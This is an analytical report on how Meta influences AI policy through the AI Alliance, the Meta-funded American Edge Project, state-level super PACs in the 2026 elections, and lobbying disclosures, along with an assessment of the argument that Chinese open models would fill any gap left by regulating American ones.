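Other groups have often argued for Meta's positions on AI alongside the company, and sometimes before it did. The AI Alliance, which Meta founded with IBM, is a coalition of companies and universities that mostly does technical work. The American Edge Project is an advocacy group that Facebook, as Meta was then called, paid to set up. Legislators who hear from the Alliance can easily find out that Meta is a member, but people who see an American Edge advertisement usually can't tell who paid for it.

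### What the AI Alliance does

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included chip companies such as AMD and Intel, AI developers such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, universities such as Cornell and Yale, and public bodies such as NASA and CERN. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were not among them. The founders promised a governing board, a technical oversight committee and working groups led by members, so Meta formally shares control with many organisations that have their own reasons to favour open models.

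The AI Alliance announced six aims at its launch. Only one mentioned policymakers, and it was to inform them about AI's benefits and risks. The other five covered evaluation tools, open models, software for AI chips, training in AI skills, and encouraging open development.

It is harder to say how much of the technical work belongs to the Alliance itself. In its statement against SB 1047, the AI Alliance cited contributions by its members, including a model for geographic data from IBM and NASA, the StarCoder models for writing code from ServiceNow and Hugging Face, and Meta's Llama 3. IBM and NASA had published their model several months before the Alliance existed, and Meta would surely have released Llama 3 without it. Still, by citing this work, the Alliance could speak to California's legislators as a scientific community, which Meta could not have done alone.

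### The Alliance's statement and Meta's letter

The Alliance seems to have opposed SB 1047 publicly before Meta did. In its statement, it attacked an exemption for harmless models that an Assembly committee removed in June 2024, the month Meta's Rob Sherman wrote his letter.

The Alliance and Sherman both argued mainly that the bill would hold developers responsible for uses they can't control, and so leave small firms with fewer open models to build on. The Alliance put more weight than Sherman on the claim that openness improves security, and less on the lack of test standards, which it mentioned only in a complaint about "undefined benchmarks".

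The Alliance was also more willing to bargain. It preferred rules on how people use AI, but in case the bill kept its structure, it asked for three changes: an exemption that open developers could meet, duties limited to what a developer controls, and exceptions for open source throughout the bill. Meta proposed no comparable list in public. Wiener granted much of the second request by limiting the shutdown duty and narrowing the definition of derivative models. He removed the exemption instead of fixing it, and he never added general exceptions for open source.

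One of the Alliance's objections undermines its claim about security. The exemption excluded any model that experts could make hazardous by fine-tuning, and the Alliance complained that almost no model could pass such a test because fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model". This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but if strangers can add almost anything to a published model, developers can learn little from their own safety tests about what people will end up running.

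The Alliance also warned that the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI "at the 2024 level". This was an exaggeration, but it had some basis in the early text, which covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if they used less compute. As training became more efficient, the bill would have covered models that were cheaper and cheaper to train. The final text set thresholds only for compute and cost, so a developer could have kept improving its open models below them without taking on any duties.

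The Alliance's 2025 letter against New York's RAISE Act again closely resembled Sherman's wording. The Alliance does little political work, but when it has opposed a frontier AI bill, it has made the argument that matters most to Meta. Its SB 1047 statement does not list the members who approved it, so readers cannot tell whether Cornell or NASA had a view on the bill, or whether a few companies spoke for everyone.

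### Who pays for the American Edge Project

Meta's published list of organisations it worked with in 2025 includes the AI Alliance under memberships and American Edge among more than 60 "third-party groups". The company adds that neither membership nor support means it endorses a group's views. That disclaimer is sensible for a group such as a local chamber of commerce, but it omits the important fact that Facebook funded the creation of American Edge.

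American Edge is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can campaign on political issues without publicly naming its donors. It must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that shows its total income and spending. Grantable's *American Edge*, a profile compiled from these returns, gives the totals below. The group's fiscal year ends in October, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ.

| Year to October | Revenue | Expenses | Evidence that the money came from Meta |
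|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | Strong: a single donation, and Facebook confirmed that it was contributing |
| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million | Fairly good: an unnamed person who works with the group |
| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million | No donor named |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million | No donor named |
| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million | No donor named |
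| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million | No donor named |

The evidence for the first year comes from *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates large technology companies. It matched the single donation in the tax return with a Facebook spokesperson's statement of May 2020. The Washington Post's *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* also concluded from tax records that Facebook alone had founded the group, although a consultant advising the group had described Facebook in 2020 as one of "a diverse set of stakeholders". Someone who works with the group told CNBC that a $34 million donation the following year came from Facebook.

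These two donations add up to $38 million, about 23% of the $168 million that American Edge took in over six years. Meta may well have given most of the rest. Excluding investment income, revenue in the last two of those years was exactly $24,000,000 and $26,000,000. Such round totals suggest one or two large donors rather than many small ones. They don't identify the donors, and another technology company could have contributed alongside Meta, so $38 million is the most that anyone can attribute to Meta with reasonable confidence.

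Grants to other organisations made up less than 1% of American Edge's spending over the six years. According to the Tech Transparency Project, in 2020 it gave $7,500 to $25,000 each to eight of the 24 organisations in its coalition, and Facebook paid at least four more directly. Several recipients then published articles supporting American Edge's message or promoted its advertisements. One was the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, which received $15,000 that year and, by Grantable's figures, the same amount in 2024. The payments don't prove that these groups changed their views, since some would have opposed regulation anyway.

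### From antitrust to AI

In 2021, before it turned to AI, American Edge invoked competition with China to oppose a set of antitrust bills in the House of Representatives. When a House committee approved the bills in June, the group published a list of five ways it said they would let China win. In August it ran an advertisement showing the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, with the question of whether America or someone else would lead the future. By December the Tech Transparency Project had counted $5.4 million in advertising by the group, including sponsored messages in newsletters that congressional staff read.

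By early 2024 the group was applying the same argument to AI. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 advertisements between February and June of that year, costing $150,000 to $190,000 in total. The advertisements warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and one described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Many asked people to write to their representatives using a template letter that cited China's lead in AI patent filings. None said which bills American Edge opposed.

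Transformer's figure covers only Facebook and is about half a percent of what American Edge spent that fiscal year. The tax totals don't show how much of the rest went to AI, so the group's total budget is poor evidence of the size of its AI campaign.

American Edge also used polls in the campaign against the antitrust bills. It commissioned five from the research company Ipsos between October 2020 and September 2021, and its advisers quoted the results in newspaper articles. In one poll, 81% of voters said it was dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology.

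That result is believable but is weak evidence of views on regulation, because the question contains no trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that independent researchers get similar answers when they ask about leadership alone. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research survey that put the trade-off to 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. People can want to stay ahead of China and still think that safety rules are worth some risk of falling behind.

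American Edge later published a report on China's open models, which Fox News covered as an exclusive. The report called these models a "Trojan horse" for the values of the Chinese Communist Party and criticized America and Europe for focusing on regulation while China exported AI. It recommended avoiding "unilateral restrictions on exporting and access to U.S. AI systems", which is close to what Meta sought in Washington. Fox described American Edge as "a pro-tech advocacy group" and did not mention Meta.

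### Disclosure, and activity in 2026

The Washington Post asked Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, about disclosure. He defended leaving Meta out of advertisements and opinion articles by saying that American Edge had displayed Facebook's name prominently on its own front page since its launch, while the Post doesn't print Amazon's name on its front page. The comparison weakens his defense because the Post discloses its ownership by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in articles about Amazon, where readers need to know it. The equivalent for American Edge would be naming Meta in every advertisement about regulating Meta's business.

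In 2020 American Edge paid for a paper on technology and national security by the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank. The last page discloses American Edge's funding, but the paper does not identify American Edge's own funders.

When Transformer asked Kelly about the AI advertisements, he replied that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the leader in technology and that losing this lead would endanger national security. He defended the message but didn't explain why the advertisements should not name the company behind it.

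Public evidence shows that American Edge still existed in 2026, but not that it was campaigning. Kelly was still writing about AI policy in the second half of 2025, judging by FedScoop's author page *Doug Kelly*, which lists an article with a photograph from July of that year. The tax authorities received a new return from the group on 10 September 2026, but it covers the year to October 2025. At the end of that year, American Edge had $4.1 million in assets and had been spending about $2.4 million a month, a rate at which the assets would last less than two more months. It must therefore have raised more money or cut its spending sharply by early 2026. The return that would show which will probably not arrive until September 2027.

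### Whether Chinese models would fill the gap

Meta and American Edge both argue that rules on American open models would let Chinese ones dominate. This argument counts against a particular rule only if the rule keeps American companies from publishing good models, people turn to Chinese models instead, and that shift does more harm than the rule prevents.

The evidence that people would turn to Chinese models is now strong. In 2025, the first year in which China led, Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads in a study of the hosting site Hugging Face and American developers for 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that users had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the most of any model family on the site. Download counts can mislead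 because automated systems fetch the same file many times. But Chinese models also led the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, according to the news report *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*.

Chinese models have also become much better. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts them at about 90% of the capabilities of an American model, at a lower cost. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* cites a report that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. American Action Forum is also on Meta's list of third-party groups, but the download figures support the same conclusion. In March 2024 Meta predicted to the Commerce Department that foreign models would replace missing American ones. By 2026 developers could choose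 from several free and capable Chinese models.

### Whether safety rules cause the gap

The evidence that regulation drives American companies out is much weaker, mainly because of the timing. Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025, when no American law restricted the release of open weights. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Luong attributes China's rise to low prices and to the decision by most Chinese labs to publish their models, which attracts users whose improvements attract more users. Meanwhile, the leading American companies mostly sold access to closed models. In July 2025, Zuckerberg gave three reasons why Meta might withhold models, and regulation was not among them.

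The threat of future laws might still have discouraged some releases. But the laws Meta's allies fought would have left most competition with China alone, because they covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, which came out in December 2024 and was the basis for the R1 model that alarmed Washington a month later, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

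6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That much training compute is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047's final text and in SB 53. An American company could have trained and published an equally good model without any duty under either. The most capable Chinese models of 2026 may have taken far more compute, so an American company matching them might exceed the threshold. SB 53 would then apply, but it would not forbid the company from publishing the model.

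Meta has a better point about enforcement. California can fine Meta, which has offices, staff and customers there, but it can do very little to a Chinese lab that has none of these and posts its weights online. A law that covered both would therefore burden the American company more. The extra burden is small if the law only requires disclosure. It could matter a great deal if the law banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, because an American company would have to withhold a model while a Chinese rival published a similar one.

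### Whether Chinese open models are a danger

American Edge's report on China describes models that deny human rights abuses and filter criticism of Chinese leaders. This is a real fault, and a company that builds a cheap product on such a model may not bother to correct it. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and running it on one's own machines sends no data to China. The report also compares Chinese AI to the 5G equipment that Huawei sold around the world. The comparison fits downloaded models poorly, because they keep working without spare parts or updates from their maker, but it fits Chinese companies' own online services better.

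Luong makes a stronger case about industry. If developers everywhere build on Chinese models, China gets their improvements, and Chinese factories and logistics firms that use the models produce data for training better ones. This would hurt American companies, but the harm would be mostly economic. A government could reasonably accept some of it to avoid a catastrophe, or decide that the catastrophe was too unlikely to justify the loss. American Edge's advertisements didn't help lawmakers make this choice because they presented only one side of it.

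The China argument is strongest when it is about marginal risk. If a Chinese lab has already published a model that can help someone attack a power grid, stopping Meta from publishing an equally capable one will prevent very little harm. But this reasoning applies only to models that are no more dangerous than those already available. It doesn't justify publishing an American model that is better than anything from China, because that would give the new abilities to everyone, including China.

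### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B for military use, training it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the model ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta replied that its policy forbade such use, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant compared with the more than a trillion dollars China was investing in AI.

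Meta was probably right that the military gain was small. The model was nearly a year old when the researchers published their paper, and was the middle size of the three that Meta had released. The case matters more because the researchers used the model in breach of Meta's licence, and Meta could do little about it. It also complicates the claim that American open models strengthen America against China, because anything that Meta publishes for its allies is available to the Chinese army on the same day.

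By 2026 this objection had weakened somewhat, because Chinese researchers could use models from Alibaba or Moonshot and had little reason to choose Llama. Some American officials and companies think those models owe much to American ones through distillation. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they did not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs, which had also made genuine innovations. If he is right, closing American models would slow China less than supporters of closing them hope.

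### Zuckerberg against a ban on Chinese models

In July 2026 the debate in Washington turned to restrictions on the Chinese models themselves. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which drew attention for its coding abilities, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that Chinese companies could face sanctions over the alleged theft of American technology. In a Financial Times interview published on 28 July, Zuckerberg said that banning advanced Chinese models would not be "an effective solution". He wanted American companies to find out "systematically" what was holding them back, according to AsiaOne's *Meta's Zuckerberg warns against curbs on Chinese AI models* (2026).

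In *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*, Constantin (2026) adds that Zuckerberg implicitly criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for asking the government to restrict powerful models, which he thought would concentrate power. Like the startups urging Trump not to block Chinese open-weight models, Zuckerberg opposed a ban, and he repeated this position in his essay two weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the essay as part of a coordinated media blitz.

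This does not outright contradict the earlier warnings. Neither Meta, in its submissions, nor American Edge, in the recommendations Fox quoted from its report, had asked for a ban on Chinese models. They asked the government to leave American models alone, and Zuckerberg still wanted that. A ban would also do little about the problem they described, the worldwide spread of Chinese models. It could stop an American company from using Qwen, but not one in Brazil or Indonesia, and it would deprive American startups of a cheap tool that their foreign competitors could still use.

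But the interview fits badly with American Edge's description of Chinese models as a Trojan horse. A group that believed this would want them kept out of American banks and hospitals at least. Zuckerberg treated them as strong competitors that American companies should beat with better products. His view is more sensible, but it makes the danger from China look smaller, and that danger was supposed to be large enough to justify doing without safety rules.

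The proposed remedy also changed. American Edge blamed unnamed "anti-innovation legislation" in its 2024 advertisements, and American and European efforts to regulate AI in a later report. In August 2026 Zuckerberg asked for the removal of "hurdles" to American open models, but he mostly described limits on training data and distillation, not safety laws. This complaint is more specific and may be a better one. It also suggests that Zuckerberg did not consider frontier safety laws the main reason Chinese open models had pulled ahead.

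Meta had another reason to oppose a ban, regardless of its views on China. To enforce one, the government would need legal authority to stop Americans from downloading or using published weights, and a later administration could use that authority against Meta's models too.

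## Super PACs for state elections

The committees Meta created for the 2026 elections have to name their donors, unlike the American Edge Project. Meta launched the first, for California, in August 2025 and announced a second for other states a month later. Before that, according to Common Dreams, Meta had mostly stayed out of campaigns, apart from small donations and gifts to presidential inaugurations.

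Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* lists the second committee's three aims: promoting American technology companies, advocating AI progress, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Rachel Holland, a Meta spokesperson, said the committee was a response to poorly crafted state proposals that could hurt the United States in its race with China.

None of these aims mentions open models, and the one about parents concerns Meta's social networks at least as much as its AI. A friendly legislator could help Meta on data centres, children's accounts or frontier AI, and the filings don't show which of these Meta cared about most. The election spending is therefore weaker evidence of Meta's position on open models than its letter against SB 1047.

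Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told CIO Dive that the industry's effort was a bit surprising because the proposed state rules weren't stringent. He thought the companies were preparing for bigger demands later. That would fit Meta's mild reaction to SB 53.

### Why state races are cheap

Illinois has 118 state House districts and only 17 congressional ones, so a candidate for the state House has about a seventh as many people to reach. Local races also get little news coverage, and a few mailers can make an unknown candidate familiar. Meta's Illinois committee spent about $750,000 on four legislative primaries, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*:

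$750,000 ÷ 4 = $187,500 per race

In the same year, two networks of AI super PACs spent $21.3 million for and against a single congressional candidate in New York (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). At the Illinois price, that would have paid for more than 110 races. State legislatures also pass bills much more easily than Congress, so a company worried about new laws gets more for its money by spending on state races.

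Influencing state elections costs more in California. Before the June primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million on one Assembly district covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties.

### How the money reaches a voter

A super PAC can take unlimited money from a company but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. In California, such groups are called independent expenditure committees. The Los Angeles Times' *Record-setting outside money pouring into California governor's race* (2026) notes that people have long considered the separation between these committees and campaigns easy to get around.

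Each committee that Meta funds reports the company's contributions to an agency that depends on where the committee operates. The national committee, which stays out of federal races, files with the IRS, and the California committee files with California's secretary of state. Texas and Illinois have their own election agencies.

The committee also reports what it then pays pollsters, consultants and advertising firms. In Texas, the reports show that Meta gave $1.365 million in February 2026 and that the committee spent more than $1.2 million on advertising, mail and voter outreach, according to Texas Scorecard's *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries*. About $495,000 of that spending supported Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

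The committee's reports call it "Forge the Future Project with Meta", so anyone who reads them can see who paid. But the advertisement for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low and mentioned neither AI nor data centres, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). Even if the advertisement carried the committee's full name, a viewer hearing about taxes would have no reason to connect it with AI laws.

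Meta's rivals do the same. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements by AI super PACs in the state's congressional races didn't mention AI, when polls showed most voters were sceptical of it. Coverage of Meta's spending in Illinois and California reported the amounts and the candidates, but not whether the advertisements mentioned AI.

### The four committees

Meta gave $20 million in 2025 to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), which Brian Rice leads. Freeman of Newsmax, citing Politico's account of the filings, reports that the group still had $19.7 million at the start of 2026.

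The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million in September 2025 and can work in many states. Republican strategist Brian Baker runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Quartz reported that Zuckerberg hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans. By the end of 2025, the committee had spent about $329,000, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers.

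The other two committees began spending in February 2026. Forge the Future Project backs Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats, so Meta can support whichever party matters in a state without asking that party's voters to trust a group that also backs its opponents.

| Committee | Who runs it | Whom it supported | Reported spending on races | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Brian Rice of Meta | Five Democrats for the state legislature; Xavier Becerra for governor | $2.6 million; about $1.2 million for Becerra | At least three of the five won; Becerra won |
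| American Technology Excellence Project | Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions | No named candidates reported | None reported | None reported |
| Forge the Future Project | Treasurer Khaki Brownlow; manager not reported | Texas Republicans for comptroller and the legislature | More than $1.2 million | Not reported |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Not reported | Four Illinois Democrats for the state legislature | About $750,000 | One of four won |

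Filings show that the Texas and Illinois targets were state races, not congressional races as Common Dreams described them. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, a profile based on the committee's filings, gives the committee's purpose as supporting or opposing "state and local candidates" and lists Meta as a related organisation. The Texas reports show spending on statewide and legislative races, and all four Illinois candidates were running for the state legislature. The difference matters because a state legislator can vote on a bill like SB 53 but not on federal preemption.

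### What became of the money

The national committee refunded $22 million to Meta in July and August 2026, and the California committee refunded $3 million in August, according to Anastasakos. That leaves:

$45 million + $20 million − $22 million − $3 million = $40 million

People can easily mistake this for what Meta spent on the elections. It is the amount that Meta left with the two committees, $23 million with the national one and $17 million with the Californian one. The spending that press accounts tie to particular races is far smaller:

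$1.2 million (Texas) + $0.75 million (Illinois) + $2.6 million (California legislature) + $1.2 million (Becerra) ≈ $5.8 million

That is about a seventh of the $40 million, if the Texas and Illinois money came out of the original $65 million. The Houston Chronicle linked the Texas committee to the $45 million, but the Texas reports list Meta itself as the donor. If Meta paid the two smaller committees separately, it gave more than $65 million in total, and the two larger ones spent even less of their share.

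Los Angeles Times' *Becerra backers with business in Sacramento spend tens of millions boosting his gubernatorial bid* (2026) reports that Meta contributed nearly $1.2 million to groups backing Becerra, while Anastasakos reports that Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million to support him. These figures probably describe the same money, so the sum above counts it once.

An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), puts Meta's spending at $1.9 million by 22 June and calls the two large committees dormant. This agrees with the figures for Texas and Illinois. But the tracker doesn't list California's filings among its sources, so it could have missed spending there.

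Meta also funded a fifth group, California Leads, which gets most of its money from Meta and Google. The group spent $17 million on legislative races, mostly to support moderate Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026). The newspaper doesn't report how much of that came from each company. If Meta supplied even a third, it spent about as much through California Leads as its own four committees spent on the races listed above.

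### Results in the primaries and in November

Making Our Tomorrow did badly in the Illinois primaries in March. It supported Paul Kendrick, who won the nomination for a Chicago seat, and three candidates who lost: Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and Jaime Andrade, a sitting representative. A committee funded by two sports betting companies also supported the three who lost.

Texas held its primaries the same month. After the vote, the Texas Tribune reported how much the Meta-backed committee had spent but not how its candidates had done, so Texas can't be included in a count of wins and losses.

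Meta did better in California. Of the candidates its committee supported, Andrae Gonzalez and Annalisa Perea won Assembly seats in November, and Scott Sakakihara, a former executive of the data company Palantir, won a state Senate seat. Sakakihara received most of the $2.6 million. The Los Angeles Times doesn't give the results for the other two candidates. Becerra won the governorship.

California Leads also helped elect several Democrats, but some Republicans it supported lost, including state senator Tony Strickland and Assembly member Greg Wallis. Nathan Click, a strategist for the group, celebrated its winners and would not comment on the defeats.

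### Why wins don't measure influence

The number of Meta-backed candidates who win does not measure how much Meta's spending affected their races. If Meta's money raises a favourite's chance of winning from 95% to 97%, she will almost certainly win, but the money added only two percentage points. Raising an outsider's chance from 20% to 40% has ten times the effect, even though he will probably still lose.

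Becerra, for example, is the favourite in a state where Democratic voters outnumber Republicans nearly two to one. Donors had put $48.8 million behind him by early September, about 2.5% of it from Meta. Steve Glazer, a former California state senator who once managed a successful campaign for governor, told the Los Angeles Times that giving to Becerra by then was no longer a gamble. Donors who back a favourite are mostly paying for goodwill. The Los Angeles Times' *Early endorsements leave labor in unusual position at start of Becerra era* (2026) argues that he will take office owing unusually little to most interest groups, so Meta may not have bought much goodwill.

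The best evidence that technology money changed a result comes from the expensive Assembly district. Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her internal polling put her solidly ahead of Mark Pulido, a councilmember from Cerritos. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, mostly with money from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido advanced and won the seat in November. Briceño blames the spending for her defeat, and she may well be right, though the polling came from her own campaign and Meta supplied only part of the money.

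Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs in congressional races support candidates who already agree with them. If such a candidate would have won anyway, the legislature ends up with the same votes. The money matters when it replaces an opponent with a supporter, or when it makes someone who wasn't a supporter more careful.

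Ian Vandewalker of New York University's Brennan Center described that second effect. Politicians who know that an industry spent heavily in one election, and expect it to do so again in the next, may listen to it and fear angering it, even if it never spent money in their own race. He was speaking of Congress, but a state legislator with a small campaign budget has at least as much reason to worry. This kind of influence would show up in bills that nobody introduces or clauses that a sponsor quietly drops, rather than in election results.

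There is little sign that Meta's election spending has discouraged Illinois legislators from regulating frontier AI. The state House passed the audit bill, SB 315, unanimously in the same year that Meta spent money on House primaries. But Meta had taken no public position on it, so legislators may not have thought they were opposing the company. They might behave differently on a bill about data centres.

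Critics have also alleged corruption. Reed Showalter, a Democratic congressional candidate in Illinois, spoke of "corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech". Becerra's Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, who also had large business donors, called the donations to Becerra "legalized bribery". There is no public evidence that any candidate promised Meta a vote, and Becerra's spokesman said he wouldn't weigh contributions when making policy.

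Catherine Bracy, head of the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative, made the more careful complaint that the spending extends Silicon Valley's growing presence in California lawmaking. Her group's political arm spent $1 million on advertisements telling voters where the technology money was going. The advertisements are a reasonable response to legal spending, and Meta's disclosures make them possible.

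### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the other election money from the AI industry went to congressional races. The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its Republican arm is American Mission, and its Democratic arm is Think Big.

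On the other side, Public First favours stronger safeguards and wants states to keep their authority over AI. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, one of them for Democrats. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave one of the super PACs $1 million.

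Meta's method differs from both. Its committees spend the company's own money and answer to the company, whereas Leading the Future depends on rich individuals and investors who may disagree or lose interest. Meta also concentrated on the states. Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators, according to the anonymous tracker, but it supported them through issue ads run by a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

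Meta compares rather well on disclosure. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors either, and the tracker lists $30 million in gifts to it from undisclosed sources. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that it not use the money for elections. The condition has limited value, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

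The two networks fought their biggest battle over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may still have frightened other legislators who were thinking of writing a similar bill.

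In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, so Graham's loss may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with AI.

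Meta's focus on the states also protects its interests if Congress doesn't override state AI laws. Leading the Future wants such an override, which would make political allies in states like California and Illinois less useful to Meta. The Democratic victories in November made the industry's preferred version of an override less likely. Without one, states will keep writing the rules and Meta's spending there will matter more.

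### Why Meta took money back

Meta told reporters that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and wouldn't explain further.

One explanation is public hostility to AI. Sledge found that the two federal networks cut their spending sharply after the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and unwanted AI. Meta's refunds began the month after the Bores primary. Brockman also pulled back, later cancelling a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

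Another possible explanation is that Meta had given the committees more than they could use. The primaries it had entered in Texas and Illinois were over by the end of March and had cost about $2 million. The sizes of the refunds fit this explanation. The national committee returned 49% of its money, while the California committee, which still had an election for governor and a full slate of legislative races ahead, returned only 15%. If Meta's only motive had been fear of a backlash, it would have had as much reason to take money back in California.

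Disappointment may have contributed to the refunds, since losing three of four races in Illinois gave little reason to try the same elsewhere. A shortage of cash almost certainly did not contribute, since the refunds equal about 0.15% of the $17.1 billion that Meta agreed to pay in 2026 to settle claims that its apps endanger children.

Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* says some people at Meta worried that its outreach in Washington had leaned too far toward Republicans and catered too much to Trump. That worry could explain a change of approach in Washington, but it doesn't obviously explain refunds from committees that worked with both parties or, in California, mostly supported Democrats.

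The refunds also count somewhat against the idea that Meta mainly wanted to intimidate legislators. A large balance can intimidate them even if it is never spent, so a company with that aim would have left the money where politicians could see it. But if Meta was only recovering a surplus, it is odd that it left $23 million in a national committee with no reported candidates. It may be saving that money for later elections. California Leads, at least, has said that it will be back in 2028.

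## What disclosure filings show about Meta's spending

Meta also has to report what it spends on lobbying, which means persuading officials directly. It lobbies on children's safety, privacy, taxes and trade as well as AI, and its reports in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels don't break down the spending by subject. The totals, which people often quote as evidence of a campaign against AI regulation, therefore don't show how much Meta spent on AI.

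### The federal quarterly report

US law requires companies that employ lobbyists, and the lobbying firms they hire, to file a form called the LD-2 every quarter. Roughly, a lobbyist is someone who contacts federal officials more than once for a client or employer and spends at least a fifth of their time working for that client or employer on lobbying. The dollar total on the form covers research and preparation as well as the contacts themselves, and filers round it to the nearest $10,000.

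The filer then lists the subjects it lobbied on under broad issue codes, along with the bills, the bodies it contacted and the lobbyists involved. It doesn't have to say how much it spent on any subject or whether it supported or opposed a bill. Meta openly wants app stores to verify users' ages, for example, but it lists the App Store Accountability Act the same way it would list a bill it opposed.

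Companies can report lobbying under the lobbying law's definition or the tax code's, which also includes state legislation and appeals to the public but covers fewer federal officials. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's, so their totals aren't strictly comparable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

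The lobbying law also doesn't count published articles or comments that an agency has publicly invited as contacts with officials. Meta made its fullest case for open models in its comments to NTIA and in Zuckerberg's essays, and it didn't have to report either in a filing.

### Sacramento and Brussels

In California, companies that employ or hire lobbyists file quarterly reports with the secretary of state. These reports cover direct communication with officials about legislation and agency rules, and some payments for urging the public to contact legislators. The reports give sums to the dollar and list the bills the company lobbied on, but don't show how much it spent on each one.

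An unofficial tally of Meta's California filings comes to $1,036,728 for the first nine months of 2025, half of it from April to June. The legislature was considering both SB 53 and an age-verification bill that Meta supported that year, and the filings don't show which one Meta spent more on. In Ohio, Meta named 14 agents and several bills for the last four months of 2025, including one on deepfakes and one on parental controls in app stores, according to Ohio JLEC's *View Employer Legislative AER* (2026).

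Organisations join the EU Transparency Register because senior EU officials generally won't meet unregistered lobbyists. The register's definition of lobbying covers meetings, events, campaigns and position papers, and companies report their own estimate of the cost once a year, in bands. For 2023, Meta reported spending €9,000,000 to €9,999,999, with 41 people doing the equivalent of 18.45 full-time jobs, according to LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries* (2024).

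Two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, add up these entries every two years using the lowest value in each band. For 2025 they put Meta first among technology companies, at €10 million of the industry's €151 million, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Euronews (2025) reported from the same study that Meta's spending rose by €2 million in two years. The real increase may have been little more than half that, because this method would count a rise from €8.9 million to €10 million as €2 million.

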